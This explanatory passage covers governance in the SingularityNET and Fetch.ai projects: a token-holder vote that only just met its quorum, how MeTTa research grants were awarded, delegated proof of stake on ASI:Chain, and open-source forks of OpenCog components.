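Fetch.ai's token holders voted separately from April 8 to 13. Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) records that 99.55% of the votes were in favour and that turnout was 43.79%, just above the required 40%. The proposal would have failed if the holders of about 21 million of the 242 million tokens counted had not voted, so not voting was more effective for opponents than voting no.

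Research grants went through a different process. In October 2024, Goertzel's *Grants for developing AI code in MeTTa language* invited programmers to apply for funding to work on specific projects within his team's plan for Hyperon. The programme offered $1.25 million across 14 areas, according to IT Brief UK. The Social Media Monthly's *Democratizing AI for good* reported that small panels of experts from SingularityNET's research teams would choose the winners, but Granted AI, a website that lists grants, describes the selection as community-driven peer review. Even if other community members commented on the proposals, SingularityNET had already chosen the research topics.

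Some plans aim to share power more widely. In September 2024 SingularityNET's Supervisory Council published a "Decentralization Blueprint", according to Lawrence Jengar's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Releases Final Supervisory Council Progress Update* (2024). In the DL News interview, Goertzel names delegated proof of stake as one of ASI:Chain's democratic mechanisms. Under delegated proof of stake, token holders choose who runs the computers that confirm transactions, which gives them a say over the blockchain but not over what researchers study.

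There seems to be no public record of token holders deciding a research question by vote. Goertzel and his colleagues decided to rewrite OpenCog and chose the parts of PRIMUS. OmegaClaw began with Goertzel's challenge to Hammer.

This may be for the best on technical questions, since owning tokens doesn't qualify anyone to choose between versions of PLN. But token holders could reasonably vote on how much of the budget should go to independent tests, or require the team to publish disappointing results. Either would give them some control over the quality of the research without asking them to design it.

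An open licence let programmers who disagreed with a project's leaders take the code and continue on their own. Vepstas kept developing the Atomspace after Goertzel's group turned to Hyperon, and Brady needed nobody's permission to change ONA. Neither took any of the original project's money or staff with him.
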